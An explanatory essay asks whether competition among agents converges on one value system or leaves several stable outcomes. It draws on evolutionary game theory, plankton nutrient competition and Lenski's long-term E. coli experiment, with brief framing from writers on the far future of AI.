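# Does competition converge on one value system or leave several stable outcomes?

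## What it means for competition to select among values

Agents that compete for resources rarely gain them at the same rate. When the difference is due to what they value, competition changes which values are common. For example, a merchant house that values thrift may outgrow one that values display, and a sect that urges its members to have large families may outnumber one that recommends celibacy. Biologists, economists and writers on the far future of artificial intelligence all study such processes, mostly with the same few mathematical tools. A value system here means what an agent or group tries to bring about and the rules it will not break in doing so.

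People disagree about where such a process ends. On one view it ends in the same place however it began. Some value system is the best competitor there is, the others lose ground to it, and nothing anyone does early on makes a lasting difference. This is convergence, arrival at the same outcome from different starting points. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, describes a bleak form of it, in which competition strips out leisure, beauty and perhaps even consciousness until only one uniform, fully optimised strategy remains. He is unsure of it himself, and raises the possibility of an ever-changing ecosystem of strategies instead. (People might also come to agree on values by reflection. That is a separate process, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues against expecting it.)

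The rival view holds that how well a strategy competes depends on which strategies surround it, because most of what any agent has to cope with is other agents. There can then be many Nash equilibria, sets of strategies from which no one gains by deviating alone, and a population that settles into one may stay there even though another was equally possible. Early events would still affect the outcome even if competition continued at full strength forever. Living animals, for example, carry traits that go back hundreds of millions of years, despite harsh competition throughout.

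The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a related argument in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk. He points out that when one species does very well, its rivals gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. That is why no single super-plankton fills the sea. This is an argument for variety, but a varied population can still converge, since it might arrive at the same mixture from every starting point. The number of value systems that survive therefore doesn't determine whether the survivors depend on the start.

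### Fitness, goodness and strategy

Fitness is the rate at which a type gains numbers, resources or influence relative to its rivals. Calling a type fit does not mean it is morally good. In some of the games below, the winning type can even leave everyone poorer than they were under the type it displaced.

Values also differ from the strategies that serve them. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard. The guard supplies the labour, but the parents' care for their children directs it. A better guard may win more fights, but his skill doesn't determine whose children he protects. The extreme version of this idea is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents, whatever their values, can copy any rival's way of gaining power and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. A utilitarian and a machine whose only goal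 is paperclips would fight, bargain and save in the same way, and differ only in how they finally used what they won. Competition would then select strongly among strategies but not at all among values, a state called decoupling.

Carlsmith suspects that the assumption fails in important ways. Some values rule out strategies that would win, such as lying or causing great suffering, and some require protecting something vulnerable, such as frail human bodies. Agents that care little whether their successors share their values can also skip the work of checking.

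The survival of a behaviour also doesn't show that a particular value has survived. In the discussion under Millidge's talk, one commenter distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from acting like a friend because it is advantageous. Both lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change. Then an agent that was friendly only for advantage may immediately betray its allies, and selection begins to affect the two kinds of agent differently.

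### A fixed advantage

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation. In the notation that Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, use, it reads

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − ⟨π⟩)

where xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, πᵢ is its fitness and ⟨π⟩ is the average fitness of everyone. A type above the average grows and a type below it shrinks. The equation does not require genes. It also holds when individuals imitate those who do better, with a probability proportional to the gain they expect, which is why it can serve for firms and customs as well as for bacteria.

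Suppose first that each type's fitness is fixed. The average fitness then cancels out when two types are compared, and the ratio of the fitter type's share to the other's grows exponentially at a rate equal to the difference in their fitness. If a newcomer has a 1% advantage per generation and starts as one in a million of the population, the ratio of its share to the rest must rise from about 1:1,000,000 to 99:1 for it to reach 99%. That is a factor of about 99 million. The natural logarithm of that factor is 18.4, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 1,840 generations.

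The calculation uses no information about the other types. If they differ among themselves but all trail the newcomer by at least 1%, the newcomer takes over sooner. If it starts at one in a thousand, the time falls to about 1,150 generations. The starting share therefore affects when the newcomer takes over but not whether it does, which is the convergence view in its purest form.

The replicator equation leaves out chance because it describes an infinitely large population. One of the models Traulsen and Hauert use for finite populations is the Moran process. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to fitness, produces a copy that replaces an individual chosen at random. By their formula, a lone newcomer with a fixed 1% fitness advantage in a population of a million has only about a 1% chance of taking over, and otherwise dies out while it is still rare. Once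 it has 500 copies, its chance is above 99%. Chance can therefore keep a fitter type out permanently if it arises only once, but can only delay it if it keeps arising through mutation or invention.

### When fitness depends on the rivals

It is a strong assumption that a type's fitness is fixed, because fitness can depend on how common the type and its rivals are. This is called frequency-dependent selection. *Evolutionary biology* gives the example of stags. Heavy antlers help while they are rare, because their owners win contests quickly and safely. Once most stags have them, fights escalate, injuries increase, and a stag that puts fewer resources into antlers may leave more young.

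Two types are enough to display most of what can happen. Let A and B meet at random and collect these payoffs:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A receives | a | b |
| B receives | c | d |

If A has share x, its average payoff is ax + b(1 − x), and B's is cx + d(1 − x). A's lead over B is therefore

(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)

and the replicator equation becomes x(1 − x) times that lead. The lead is a straight line in x, so it changes sign at most once, and the signs at the two ends determine the outcome. When A is nearly universal the lead is a − c, and a rare B can invade only if this is negative. When B is nearly universal the lead is b − d, and a rare A can invade only if this is positive.

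If a > c and b > d, A does better at every mix and ends with the whole population; with both inequalities reversed, B does. If a < c and b > d, each type does better when it is rare, and the population comes to rest at a stable mixture of the two. If a > c and d > b, each does better when it is common, so all-A and all-B are both stable. Setting the lead to zero gives the share at which the types do equally well:

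x* = (d − b)/(a − c + d − b)

In the mixed case the population settles at x*, but when both ends are stable, x* is the threshold between them. Each side of the threshold is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to a given equilibrium.

These cases match familiar games, which *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) sorts by their outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors do better whatever the others do. With payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being the victim, selection takes a population of cooperators who earn 3 and turns it into one of defectors who earn 1. The stag hunt has two stable ends. Let a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, and the threshold is two-thirds. A population that starts with 70% A ends as all A and earns 4 a head. One that starts with 60% ends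 as all B and earns 2, and selection holds it there. (B has the larger basin, which makes it "risk dominant".)

The usual example of a mixture is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals contest a prize worth 2. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4. Doves only display, and give way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and is injured half the time, for an average of (2 − 4)/2 = −1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. Two doves average 1 each. So a = −1, b = 2, c = 0, d = 1, and x* = 1/2. Whether the population starts with 1% hawks or 99%, it ends up with equal numbers of hawks and doves, and everyone averages 0.5. A population of only doves would average 1. If the prize is 6 instead, hawks take over entirely and average 1 each, whereas a population of only doves would average 3.

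### Strategies that resist invasion

The game simplifies an earlier model. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why snakes wrestle without using their fangs and deer spare an opponent that turns its flank. They introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by a rare alternative. The exact definition has two conditions. First, no alternative may do better against a population playing the strategy. Second, if an alternative does equally well, the established strategy must do better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself. A Nash equilibrium needs only the first condition.

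A simulation ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Hawk, which always fights dangerously, averaged −19.5 against other Hawks. Mouse, which flees at once from danger, averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so Mice could spread in a population of Hawks, and Hawk was not stable. Retaliator, which fights harmlessly unless its opponent escalates, was stable. But when the chance of serious injury from each dangerous move was raised from 10% to 90%, striking first became an advantage and Hawk became an evolutionarily stable strategy.

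A stable mixture need not contain several kinds of agent. Maynard Smith and Price also studied contests without injury, in which the animal prepared to wait longer wins. No single waiting time is stable, because a rival can always wait slightly longer. The stable outcome is a particular spread of waiting times, which can come from a population of fixed types or from identical animals that vary their behaviour. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, concluded that mixed strategies are the likely result whenever the contestants are evenly placed. The same ambiguity applies to values, since an even mix of hawkish and dovish acts could come from two value systems or from one.

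### Cycles and drift

With three types, A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, as in rock–paper–scissors. Traulsen and Hauert cite mating strategies in lizards as a biological example. If a win adds as much payoff as a loss removes, the product of the three shares stays constant under the replicator equation, and the population cycles forever on a loop determined by its starting shares. If a win adds more than a loss removes, the population spirals in towards one-third of each type. If a win adds less, the population spirals outwards until each type in turn comes close to vanishing.

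In a finite population, one of the three types eventually dies out. If rock dies out, scissors beats paper and takes over, so the final winner depends on which type happens to disappear first. *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (2008) concludes that payoffs, population size and structure, and the exact rule by which individuals switch type all affect whether the types coexist or die out. The dynamics get more complicated with more types. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) needs five distinct patterns of arrows between strategies to classify even one special family of four-type games, and some larger games are chaotic.

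The remaining possibility is neutrality. If a = c and b = d, the two types do equally well at every mix, and the replicator equation keeps their shares constant. In a finite population, the shares drift randomly until one type takes over. Traulsen and Hauert show that a type with i members out of N has an i/N chance of taking over. Perfect strategy-stealing would make value systems neutral in this sense.

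Drift can also combine with selection. In the 1973 simulation, Mouse and Retaliator do equally well in any mix of the two, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. This tie disqualifies Retaliator as an ESS under the exact definition, though not under the rough one. It also means Mice can accumulate by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculate that once Mice exceed 7% of the population, a style that probes for weak opponents does better than Retaliator and replaces it as the main type, even if nothing about the contest itself has changed.

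That makes five outcomes where the dispute began with two.

| Outcome | Condition | What a different start changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single winner | one type does better at every mix | the time it takes |
| Stable mixture | each type does better when rare | the time it takes |
| Several stable equilibria | each type does better when common | which equilibrium the population reaches |
| Cycling | each type beats one rival and loses to another | the size of the swings, and so who survives them |
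| Neutrality | all types do equally well at every mix | the shares, and each type's chance of taking over |

### How history enters

Path dependence means that a lasting outcome depends on early events or starting conditions. Economists developed the idea for technologies, and *The structure of invention* (2007) traces the account of lock-in to work by Paul David in 1985 and W. Brian Arthur in 1989. In that account, a practice gains a few adherents partly by chance, others find it useful to conform, and the practice sticks. Railway gauges, an example in *Path Dependence*, show why conforming is useful, since a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

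*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) sets out an exact model in which customers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that, on average, half the arrivals naturally prefer one technology and half prefer the other. Suppose this preference is worth 10 units and every earlier adopter adds 1. At first everyone follows their preference, and the lead wanders like a running tally of coin tosses. Once one technology is 11 adopters ahead, even people who dislike it choose it, and so does everyone after them. With these numbers, that takes 121 arrivals on average. The order in which people happen to arrive determines which technology wins, and it may be the worse one. If adoption adds nothing, neither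 technology gets locked in and the market tends to an even split. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) had already described this contrast, noting that small accidents do not always average out under increasing returns.

Some writers expect values to behave the same way on the largest scale. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future turns out to be. The figure is his judgement and does not come from a model like Arthur's.

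History can affect which values prevail both under neutrality and when there are several stable equilibria. Under neutrality, selection does nothing, so it neither corrects an early accident nor protects it from later ones. With several stable equilibria, selection preserves the early accident by pushing back every small departure from it. Finding ten isolated populations with different value systems would therefore not be enough to tell which of the two was responsible, but a disturbance would help. If a twentieth of one population were converted to another's values, the converts' share would have no tendency to return to zero under neutrality, while at a stable equilibrium it would shrink back unless the conversion was large enough to cross the threshold.

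## Plankton competing for nutrients

Phytoplankton, the drifting algae of lakes and seas, live on light and dissolved minerals. They affect one another largely by using up the same minerals, so they are a good place to look for a single winner. A species' fitness falls as its rivals multiply, so the calculation for a fixed advantage no longer applies. But if only one mineral is scarce, rivals affect a species only by changing how much of that mineral is left in the water.

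### One scarce nutrient

In summer many lakes run low on dissolved phosphate, and sometimes on silicate and nitrate. As Sommer (1983), in *Algal Nutrient Competition in Continuous Culture*, points out, the ability to grow efficiently at low concentrations then becomes critical. Biologists usually describe growth with the Monod equation:

growth rate = rR/(K + R)

Here R is the concentration of the nutrient, r is the growth rate when the nutrient is plentiful, and K is the concentration at which growth reaches half of r. The population also loses cells at a rate m, through death or, in a laboratory vessel, through the outflow. It holds steady when rR/(K + R) = m, and solving for R gives

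R* = mK/(r − m)

When R is above R*, the population grows and uses more of the nutrient, which lowers R. When R is below R*, the population shrinks and the nutrient recovers. A species living alone therefore brings the nutrient concentration in the water to its own R*, provided the concentration in the supply is higher than R*.

Now put two species in the same water, with m = 0.2 per day for both.

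| | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 2 |
| K | 1 | 4 |
| R* | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Net growth per day at R = 20 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Net growth per day at R = 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Net growth per day at R = 0.25 | 0 | −0.08 |

In nutrient-rich water, species 2 grows about twice as fast as species 1 and is ahead after a few days. But below a nutrient concentration of 2, species 1 grows faster. At 0.44, species 2 stops growing, while species 1 keeps increasing and lowers the concentration to 0.25. Species 2 then loses half its remaining cells roughly every eight days.

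With one limiting nutrient, the species with the lowest R* displaces all the others, a process ecologists call competitive exclusion. Even if species 2 starts with a million cells for every cell of species 1, it cannot hold the nutrient below 0.44, and species 1 still increases at that level. The starting numbers affect only how long the takeover takes.

The winner still depends on the conditions. The two species have equal R* values when m is two-thirds. If m rises to 0.8, R* is 4 for species 1 and 2.67 for species 2, so species 2 wins from any starting point. A process can therefore converge even when no competitor is best in every environment.

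### Diatoms in the laboratory

The ecologist David Tilman tested the theory on diatoms, algae that build shells of silica and so need silicate as well as phosphate. He took the growth constants of two freshwater species, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, from cultures short of one nutrient or the other. He then compared the theory's predictions with the results of 76 long-term experiments in which the two species grew together at points along a gradient of nutrient supply.

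*Asterionella* became dominant when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* became dominant when silicate limited both. The two coexisted stably when each was limited by a different nutrient. A second model, which accounts for nutrients stored inside cells, made similar predictions, so the agreement does not depend on the Monod equation being exactly right.

Later experiments extended the result, though they agreed with the theory less consistently. Tilman (1981), in *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, ran every pairing of four species and found that the results "often agreed" with the theory. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* tested *Asterionella* against another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, in competition for silicate at temperatures from 8° to 24°C. As their growth constants predicted, *Asterionella* won below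 20°C and *Synedra* won above it. The winner changed with temperature, as it did with mortality in the calculation above.

Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012) list further controlled tests with bacteria, animal plankton and land plants. But of 1,333 papers citing the two publications that developed the theory, only 26 contained well-designed tests of its predictions, and most of those tests were done in laboratories or other small artificial systems. There is good evidence that the species with the lowest R* wins when an experimenter keeps conditions steady, but much less evidence that it does in open water.

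### Two nutrients and the first arrival

Models with two nutrients usually assume Liebig's law of the minimum, under which a species grows only as fast as its most limiting nutrient allows. Each species then has two R* values. If one species has the lower value for both nutrients, it excludes the other as before. Suppose instead that species A needs a phosphate level of 1 and a silicate level of 2 to maintain its population, species B needs a phosphate level of 2 and a silicate level of 1, and the inflow contains 10 of each nutrient.

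The outcome depends on how much of each nutrient the two species use. Suppose A takes up 2 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, and B takes up 2 units of phosphate for each unit of silicate. A population of A alone grows until silicate falls to 2. By then it has removed 8 units of silicate and 4 of phosphate. The remaining 6 units of phosphate are more than B needs, so B can invade. By the same arithmetic, A can invade a population of B, so the two coexist.

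If the uptake ratios are swapped and everything else stays the same, a population of A alone lowers phosphate to 1, where B, which needs 2, cannot grow. A population of B alone lowers silicate to 1, where A cannot grow. Whichever species becomes established first keeps the other out, which ecologists call a priority effect.

The general condition follows from the standard equations for nutrient uptake. Let uA and uB be the amounts of silicate that A and B take up per unit of phosphate, and let

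q = (silicate supply − A's R* for silicate)/(phosphate supply − B's R* for phosphate)

with both differences positive. B can invade an established population of A when q < uA, and A can invade an established population of B when q > uB. This gives coexistence when uB < q < uA and a priority effect when uA < q < uB. In the example q is 1, and the swap exchanges uptake ratios of 2 and 1/2. If q lies above both ratios, phosphate is the scarcer nutrient and A wins from any start. If q lies below both, B does.

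The species coexist when each uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth, because each then slows its own growth more than its rival's. Tilman's two diatoms coexisted stably, so they fit this case. When each species uses relatively more of the nutrient that limits the other, the first to arrive wins. Its early lead can become permanent without any direct fighting, because it leaves its rival too little to live on.

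### When selection maximises something

With one nutrient, selection minimises R*, so the species with the lowest R* wins regardless of which arrived first. With two, there may be no single ranking of species that predicts the winner. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) gives the exact condition for such a ranking to exist. Selection maximises some quantity, whatever types are available, only if the environment acts on all types along a single dimension. This means that every environment can be placed on one scale from poor to rich, and that each type has a point on the scale above which it grows and below which it shrinks.

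The exact statement uses ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a small number of individuals of type X in environment E. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its growth, including its rivals. An established type has ρ = 0, and a newcomer can invade if its ρ is positive. An optimisation principle is a function ψ(X) that evolution maximises under any constraint on the available types. Metz and colleagues prove that one exists if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

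sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

Here φ measures the quality of the environment and ψ measures a type's ability to cope with a bad one. For a single nutrient, φ is R and ψ is −R*, so the equation means that a species grows when R is above its R*.

It also explains why the winner is the type that can survive in the poorest environment. An established type X has zero growth, so the quality of its environment must be −ψ(X). A newcomer Y can grow there only if ψ(Y) is larger than ψ(X). Once Y takes over, the quality of the environment falls to −ψ(Y). Every successful invasion therefore leaves the environment poorer, until no available type can survive in anything worse. Metz and colleagues call this a *Verelendung* principle, after the German word for impoverishment.

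In one of their examples, birds compete for a fixed supply of 100 nest sites. Half of all birds survive the winter, and each nesting bird raises 3 young, so 200 birds compete for the sites each spring and half of them find one. If a type that raises 5 young takes over, 300 birds compete and only a third find a site. Selection has maximised the number of young per nest, but the average bird still only replaces itself and is now less likely to nest.

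In another example, types differ in how fast they reproduce in good times, how well they cope with bad times, and how much each individual degrades the shared environment. Selection maximises a combination of the first two traits but, more surprisingly, the third has no effect on which type wins. A type that does less damage gains no advantage, because its rivals benefit equally. It has no disadvantage either, unless doing less damage also slows its growth.

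The theorem rules out several of the outcomes described earlier. If selection maximises something, two types cannot each invade the other, as they do when they coexist on two nutrients, and they cannot each keep the other out, as in a priority effect. Rock–paper–scissors cycles are also impossible, because the types can be ranked from best to worst. These outcomes require an environment with at least two dimensions that matter.

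Metz and colleagues think the one-dimensional condition is rarely met in nature and is common in published models because people build their models that way. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise write that several works have shown that evolution rarely optimises. If so, competition should rarely produce a single winner that can be identified without knowing its rivals. This does not show that history usually matters, because a stable mixture also violates the condition, and populations can reach it from any starting point.

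History can matter even when the condition holds. The theorem shows that a best type would win if it appeared, but it may not appear. If each mutation changes a trait only slightly, a population can stop at a local optimum, a type that beats all similar types but would lose to a quite different one. Populations that start with different traits may stop at different optima. Mutations large enough to produce any possible type would prevent this.

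### The paradox of the plankton

Natural waters seem to contradict the principle of competitive exclusion. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species can live together in water that has little structure while competing for the same sorts of materials. Nutrients are scarce in summer, so competition should be extremely severe and leave only one species.

Competition for several nutrients allows more species to coexist than competition for one, but still fewer than are observed. At equilibrium, growth must equal losses for every surviving species, which gives one equation per species. With three nutrients there are three unknown concentrations, which could satisfy a fourth species' equation only by coincidence. More generally, the number of strategies coexisting at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of variables through which the population affects its own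 growth (Kisdi and Geritz, 2016). Phytoplankton have perhaps half a dozen limiting resources, such as nitrogen, phosphorus, silicon, iron and light, yet dozens of species coexist.

Hutchinson observed that most objections to the exclusion principle amount to a belief that nature never reaches equilibrium. Many proposed solutions rely on something outside the competition to prevent equilibrium. Changes in the weather may shift the advantage to another species before the leading one has excluded the rest. Researchers studying Lake Tahoe suggested that patches of water favour different species at the same time and mix often enough to stop any one species from taking over its patch completely. Predators and viruses can also help prevent exclusion if they attack whichever species is most common, which favours the rare ones.

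Huisman and Weissing (1999), in *Biodiversity of plankton by species oscillations and chaos*, showed that competition alone can prevent equilibrium. They simulated the standard nutrient model in constant, well-mixed water. With three nutrients, some sets of three species displaced one another in a cycle. Species 1 was the best competitor for nutrient 1 but ran short of nutrient 2, for which species 2 was the best competitor. Species 2 in turn ran short of nutrient 3, and species 3 ran short of nutrient 1. The nutrient levels never settled, which allowed more species to coexist. When they added new species in small numbers, six species coexisted on three nutrients in one simulation and nine did in another.

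With five nutrients the fluctuations became chaotic, and twelve species persisted for more than 250,000 simulated days, or nearly 700 years. Two runs that began with almost identical numbers of each species gradually lost all resemblance. Early chance events therefore affected which species was common on a given later day, but they gave no species lasting dominance, so this is not path dependence.

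More dimensions permit variety but do not guarantee it, and a single winner remained possible in this model. Huisman and Weissing varied how well one of five species grew on the nutrient that limited it most. That species excluded the other four when it competed strongly for the nutrient, while all five coexisted, steadily or with mild oscillations, when it competed weakly. At intermediate strengths, their populations fluctuated chaotically.

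Huisman and Weissing considered the paradox "essentially solved", but a simulation cannot establish that. They showed that competition could maintain the variety, but something else may do so in the sea. *The paradox of the plankton*, a later modelling study, finds that the chaos arises only under particular assumptions, including that the nutrient supply responds to the concentration already in the water. It concludes that the mechanism may be important where nutrients diffuse up from deeper water and is probably less important where other processes deliver them.

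There is also evidence from living plankton. Elisa Benincà and Jef Huisman studied a food web from the Baltic Sea in which the numbers of the various plankton fluctuated chaotically (University of Amsterdam, 2009). This supports the absence of equilibrium, but the food web included predators, so it doesn't show that competition for nutrients was the cause. *Why plankton communities have no equilibrium*, by Scheffer, Rinaldi and colleagues, adds that total algal biomass can follow a regular pattern even while the individual species are unpredictable.

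### From species to values

Millidge, who uses the variety of plankton in his argument about AI, concedes that plankton presumably have no values. This weakens the comparison, because plankton species differ in how they obtain resources, while groups with different values may obtain them in the same way.

Suppose two groups of agents need the same land and energy but want to build different things with them. Their disagreement does not give them separate niches, so if one group can get by on less, it displaces the other. Different values would help the groups coexist in the way that different nutrient needs help plankton coexist only if those values caused the groups to run short of different resources.

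Having many niches also does little to protect a trait that slows growth within one of them. If a variant of species 1 from the first example (r = 1, K = 1, R* = 0.25) diverts a tenth of its growth to something that does not help it survive or reproduce, its r falls to 0.9, its R* rises to 0.29, and the original excludes it. The same would happen in each niche of a community with many species at equilibrium. The diversion could last only if it brought a compensating advantage, such as fewer losses to grazing animals. In this example, cutting m from 0.2 to 0.18 would be just enough to bring R* back to 0.25.

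## Twelve bacterial populations given the same start

A lake's history happens only once, so it cannot show whether a second run from the same start would end with the same species. Researchers can test this kind of question with bacteria by starting several flasks identically. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve initially identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and kept them all on the same food at the same temperature. The experiment has now run for more than 80,000 generations, according to *Simulating the host niche*, a review of laboratory evolution.

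Every 24 hours, researchers move 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). After this hundredfold dilution, the bacteria can regrow a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, each day. A mutant that leaves more descendants by the next transfer makes up a larger share of the bacteria moved to the new flask.

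Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so the researchers can test a revived ancestor in competition with its descendants or restart a population from any stored point. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, also used the samples to sequence all twelve populations at 500-generation intervals.

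The twelve populations share an ancestor and an environment, so a lasting difference between them must come from chance, mainly from which mutations arose and in what order. Agreement between them is weaker evidence of convergence, because they all started from the same point.

### How similar the populations became

Researchers measure fitness by mixing an evolved population with a reference strain and counting both before and after they compete. A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white. Fitness is the ratio of their growth rates, so a value of 1.05 means the evolved cells grow 5% faster than the reference.

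The populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, with w for average fitness relative to the ancestor and t for the number of generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

The first curve has a ceiling of about 1.70. The second, a power law, flattens but has no ceiling.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
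|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The curves differ so little over the experiment that Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further competitions to tell them apart. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first curve predicts a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The measured gain was 5.1%. Even with constant conditions and one limiting sugar, the bacteria had not reached a best type and showed no sign that they soon would.

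The populations had not become equally fit either. Researchers compared fitness in nine of the twelve, because two no longer formed colonies that could be counted reliably and one had evolved a different diet. A typical pair of the nine differed in fitness by several per cent. The three fittest had all evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original. The least fit, Ara+1, also gained the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although mutations usually help unfit bacteria more than fit ones. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it had got stuck among genotypes with little room for improvement. The other five still differed by 1–2%, which is small compared with a total gain of around 70%, but these differences showed no sign of disappearing.

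The populations resemble one another less in their DNA. Some genes acquired beneficial mutations in most or all of the populations, but the exact mutations were rarely the same. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find that across many experiments, replicate populations are most alike in overall fitness, less alike in their traits and least alike in their mutations. Populations that perform equally well in their home environment tend to differ more when moved to another.

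Bacteria, like the friendly agents discussed earlier, can behave alike for a long time and differ only when circumstances change. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* gives a recent example. In the study, 24 new populations, started from the ancestor and five of Lenski's populations, grew for 1,000 generations with either carbon or nitrogen in short supply. Their susceptibility to antibiotics depended on their earlier evolution, not on which element was scarce.

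### Citrate

The medium also contains plenty of citrate, which is there to bind iron. Most *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because they cannot bring it into the cell. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used it. By generation 31,500, a weak citrate-user had appeared in the population called Ara−3. Shortly after generation 33,000, its improved descendants became the majority, and the population grew several-fold. No other population had evolved the ability by generation 65,000.

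Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, set out to explain why citrate use took so long to evolve and did so only once. One possibility was an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, and the other was an ordinary mutation that had an effect only in cells that already carried certain earlier ones. The frozen samples could distinguish between these explanations. If the mutation was merely rare, cells from every stage of Ara−3's past should produce citrate-users equally often, but if it depended on earlier mutations, later cells should produce them more often.

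*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount 2011) reports that cells from later samples produced citrate-users significantly more often than earlier cells did. None appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. The ancestral result alone implies that the change was very rare. If each ancestral cell had a probability p of becoming a citrate-user, the chance of seeing none in 8.4 trillion would be about e^(−8.4 × 10¹² × p), which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 2.8 trillion.

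At least one preparatory mutation had therefore arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before it had any visible effect. It did not work by raising the general mutation rate. Blount sequenced 29 samples and found that the final step was a duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a control region that is active when oxygen is present. Extra copies of the new arrangement then strengthened the ability to use citrate.

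Competition may also have contributed to the delay. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the innovation depended on the population keeping the potential for it until competition subsided. A weak ability to use citrate gives a cell little advantage if its rivals are still evolving large improvements in their use of glucose.

The replays are strong evidence that early accidents changed what Ara−3 was likely to evolve. They are much weaker evidence about the other eleven populations, since they restarted only Ara−3 from earlier points in its history. *E. coli* has since evolved citrate use in a separate experiment through equivalent mutations, so the ability does not require Ara−3's exact history. Even 80,000 generations are too few to tell whether the other populations cannot evolve it or just need more time. If they just need more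 time, history has affected only when the ability evolves.

### A landscape with two peaks

Whether a population gets stuck depends on how its mutations interact. A mutation's effect can depend on which other mutations the cell carries, which biologists call epistasis. Without it, the order of mutations would make no lasting difference. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* identifies epistasis as a possible reason that history matters.

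Take three possible mutations, A, B and C, with the following fitness for each combination.

| Mutations carried | Fitness |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| A | 1.06 |
| B | 1.04 |
| C | 0.99 |
| A and B | 1.02 |
| A and C | 1.03 |
| B and C | 1.12 |
| A, B and C | 1.03 |

Biologists picture such a table as a landscape in which height is fitness and each mutation is one step. This landscape has two peaks, combinations from which any one step lowers fitness. One is A alone, with a fitness of 1.06, and the other is B with C, at 1.12.

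Both A and B raise the ancestor's fitness. If A arises first and takes over, B, which would have raised the ancestor's fitness by 4%, now lowers fitness from 1.06 to 1.02. C lowers it too, so the population stays at 1.06. If B takes over first, A becomes harmful, while C, which harms the ancestor, raises fitness from 1.04 to 1.12. In the citrate case, B would correspond to a preparatory mutation and C to the one that switched on the transporter, though the early mutations in Ara−3 need not have been beneficial on their own.

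Chance determines which peak a population reaches. Suppose A and B arise equally often, and so rarely that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next appears. In a large population, the Moran formula used earlier gives a single A mutant about a 5.7% chance of taking over and a single B mutant about a 3.8% chance. A therefore takes over first about 60% of the time. Of twelve identical populations, about seven would end at the lower peak and five at the higher one.

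Fitness in this example does not depend on how common any type is, so enough B-and-C cells added to a population of A would take over. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a few newcomers fail even when everyone would be better off adopting their strategy.

A landscape with several peaks can still produce nearly the same result every time. If A arose a hundred times as often as B, more than 99% of populations would end at A. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports an example in real bacteria, where the same adaptations recurred across populations even though many of them helped only after particular earlier mutations. Twelve populations could therefore agree even if there were a second peak that none of them happened to reach.

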